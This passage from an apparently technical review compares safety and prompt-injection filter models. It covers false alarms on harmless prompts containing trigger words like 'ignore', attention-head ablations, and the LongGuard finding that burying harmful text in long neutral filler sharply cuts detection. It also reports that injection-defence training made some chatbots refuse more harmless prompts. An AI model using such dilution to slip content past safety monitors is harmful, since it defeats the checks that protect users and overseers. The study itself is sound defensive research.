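| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite Guardian's rise is from two sentences to six and then twelve, out of 113. These rates are far below those of the 2024 injection filters, but the difference isn't necessarily progress, since Llama Guard 3 had one false alarm both here and in Li and Liu's test two years earlier. Filters for harmful content are less likely to learn to treat "ignore" as suspicious, because they train mainly on requests for things like weapons or abuse. Shire and Kim also found that two broader safety filters raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts than the filters they had trained on injections, but the broader filters caught fewer than half of the injections.

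LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own filter, and they trained it in an unusual way. Most filters read a text and predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard starts from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that fills in hidden words, and its developers tuned it with LoRA on 40,000 examples. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them when the text carries the label "unsafe" and again when it carries the label "safe":

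score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better than "safe". Every hidden word contributes to the score, so the other words can outweigh one suspicious word. For example, if "ignore" added 2 to the score and ten ordinary words each subtracted 0.3, the score would be −1 and the verdict would be "safe".

The scoring method improved accuracy. When Lek and colleagues asked the same trained model for a one-word verdict instead, it did worse on all five data sets they compared. But they left NotInject out of that comparison, so they haven't shown that the scoring method prevented the false alarms. ShieldGemma also had no false alarms, and it used ordinary one-word verdicts.

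LLaDA-Guard did worse on a test with words closer to its own subject. It raised false alarms on 12% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, compared with 23% for WildGuard and 5% for Llama Guard 3. LLaDA-Guard may therefore depend less on single words than some of its competitors, but its perfect score on NotInject overstates the difference.

### What the base model contributes to trigger words

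Li, Yu and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, though these were chatbots trained to resist injections and not separate filters. They counted refusals of the 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words:

| Chat model | Before tuning | After StruQ training | After SecAlign training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| Mistral | 3 | 17 | 0 |

The original Llama 3 already refused a few of the trigger-word prompts. StruQ and SecAlign training both made it refuse more of them, even though its refusals of ordinary harmless prompts fell from 2.2% to below 1%. We would expect this if training had strengthened its reaction to particular words. The results for Mistral are less clear. StruQ training made it refuse more trigger-word prompts, but its refusals of ordinary harmless prompts also rose, from about 1% to 11%, so much of the increase reflects a general readiness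 to refuse. After SecAlign training, it refused none of the trigger-word prompts.

Classifiers can also pick up shortcuts from a model that nobody has tuned for the task. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple formulas to detect malicious prompts from the activations of unmodified chat models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and 0.912 when an entire collection was held out. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features had weights that shrank or changed sign when a particular collection was left out of the training data. A weight can also shift because a related feature takes over, so this doesn't prove that each feature was a shortcut. But the result agrees with the experiment on professors and nurses, in which the classifiers also used features from an untuned model.

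### Causal tests inside an injection filter

The evidence on trigger words comes mainly from behaviour and attention maps, but attention maps don't show whether the verdict depends on what the model attends to. To find the words that made LLaDA-Guard judge a prompt unsafe, Lek and colleagues ranked words by the model's attention and, separately, by how much the score changed when each word was hidden. They then replaced the highest-ranked words with harmless ones. With the smallest number of replacements, this made 38% of the prompts safe when they ranked words by hiding them and 21% when they ranked them by attention.

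Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) went further and disabled heads in an earlier version of Protect AI's filter, which is also based on DeBERTa. They scored each head by how far it pushed the verdict towards "injection" or "benign" and by how much it contributed to the residual stream. A few heads in the last two of the twelve layers dominated these scores, especially L11H6. On average, L11H6 pushed towards "injection" by 0.13 on harmless prompts that the filter wrongly flagged, 0.06 on harmless prompts it passed and 0.03 on attacks it caught.

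When Bouger and colleagues disabled the six heads that mattered most for catching attacks, the filter missed 257 more of roughly 10,000 attacks and correctly passed 50 more harmless prompts. F1 fell by only 0.014. The heads affect verdicts, but the filter works almost as well without them, perhaps because other heads compensate. The researchers did not test trigger words or examine the DeBERTa model the filter was made from. Their results are therefore consistent with a word rule that acts late in the filter, but do not show that L11H6 responds to words like "ignore" or that it did anything similar before tuning.

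### Six filters compared with their base models

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) investigated a different fault, but they compared filters with base models, which the trigger-word studies did not do. They surrounded short harmful passages with neutral Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 filters, the average share of harmful passages detected fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest.

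The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the neutral text diluting the evidence, rather than to length alone. When they filled the space by repeating the harmful passage instead, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. In six of the filters, attention to the harmful passage from the position where the filter classifies the text shrank by a factor of three to five, and the logit margin in favour of "unsafe" shrank with it.

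To find the heads that read the harmful passage, Chen and colleagues calculated a selectivity ratio for every head:

selectivity = (attention to the passage ÷ tokens in the passage) ÷ (attention to the filler ÷ tokens in the filler)

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. If a 100-token passage receives 20% of a head's attention and 10,000 tokens of filler receive 50%, the passage gets 0.002 per token and the filler gets 0.00005, so the head scores 0.002 ÷ 0.00005 = 40. The researchers ranked the heads at each length and selected the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these were slightly past the middle of the model.

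They then ran the same texts through a base model for each filter and compared how much attention each head paid to the harmful passage. These are the results at the greatest length. The "leading heads" are the 5% of heads in each model that attend to the passage most:

| Filter | Rank correlation with base | Leading heads' share of attention to the passage: base | The same: filter | Leading heads in common |
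|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.75 | 20% | 34% | 23% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 0.96 | 31% | 45% | 63% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 0.88 | 31% | 51% | 63% |
| PolyGuard | 0.88 | 28% | 43% | 53% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.82 | 31% | 39% | 57% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.79 | 26% | 39% | 17% |

The rank correlations are all at least 0.74, so heads that attended to the passage in the base model generally still did so after tuning. The leading heads' share was 8 to 20 percentage points larger in the filters. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplified existing heads rather than building a new route. Fetterman describes the same combination of inheritance and concentration, but in one pair of models instead of six.

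The last column makes the case for inheritance look weaker for Llama Guard 3 and YuFeng-XGuard, whose leading heads are mostly different from those of their comparison models. The column shows the share of leading heads in common, calculated from the paper's Jaccard index, a measure of overlap between two sets, assuming that the index compares the top 5% of heads in each model. Chance would give about 5%, so even the lowest figure is well above chance. The correlation across a thousand or so heads can be high even when the few at the top have changed a lot.

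Part of the difference for Llama Guard 3 may have the same cause as in the PowerShell study. The paper lists Llama-3.1-8B as the base model for Meta's filter, but compares the filter with a sibling model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two Nemotron filters come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and share the most leading heads with it.

The concentration also depends on text length. At 256 words, the difference between the filter and the base model ranged from almost nothing to 8 points. As the text grew, the leading heads' share fell from 29% to 20% in Llama Guard 3's comparison model but stayed at about 34% in the filter. Tuning seems to have helped these heads keep attending to the passage in long text, though not well enough to prevent the failures.

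The researchers tested whether the selected heads affect the verdict by multiplying their attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8. On texts of 8,000 words or more, detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points. Doing the same to random heads changed it by at most 0.3 points. This is causal evidence, but the comparison favours the selected heads, because a random head's attention to the passage is so small that it remains very small even when multiplied by eight.

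The gain was also modest. Removing all the filler raised detection by about 22 points, from 47.8% to 70.2%, so even the strongest amplification recovered less than a third of the detection lost to dilution. Other heads or later components must account for much of the rest.

It is also uncertain what the heads respond to. Chen and colleagues analysed them only on harmful passages, and a request surrounded by encyclopaedia articles stands out whether or not it is harmful. Running the analysis on harmless requests in the same filler would show whether the heads are specialised for harmful content or respond to any passage that differs from the surrounding text. If they respond to any such passage, their presence in the base models would be less surprising.

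### Concentrated heads without a word rule

The filters in *LongGuard* fail when the text around a harmful passage grows, even if the passage itself is unchanged, whereas Foundation-Sec fails when the wording changes, even in the same surroundings. In both comparisons, some inherited heads had more influence after tuning. Finding this pattern in a classifier therefore doesn't show which fault, if either, the classifier has.

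Two of the six filters also appear in the NotInject results, which allows a rough check of whether concentration by itself produces word rules. Relative to each filter's comparison model, the leading heads' share was 14 points higher in Llama Guard 3 and 8 points higher in Qwen3Guard. If concentration were enough, Llama Guard 3 should have been triggered more easily, but it flagged one of the 339 harmless sentences while Qwen3Guard flagged five. Llama Guard 3 also raised fewer false alarms on the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, at 5% compared with 20% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

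Two filters are too few to show that concentration makes no difference, and these two also differ in how readily they flag text in general. But Llama Guard 3 has concentrated heads and hardly reacts to these trigger words. The InjecGuard experiments suggest that training data is a more direct cause of word rules, since changing which training sentences contained the words changed the false alarms while the base model stayed the same.
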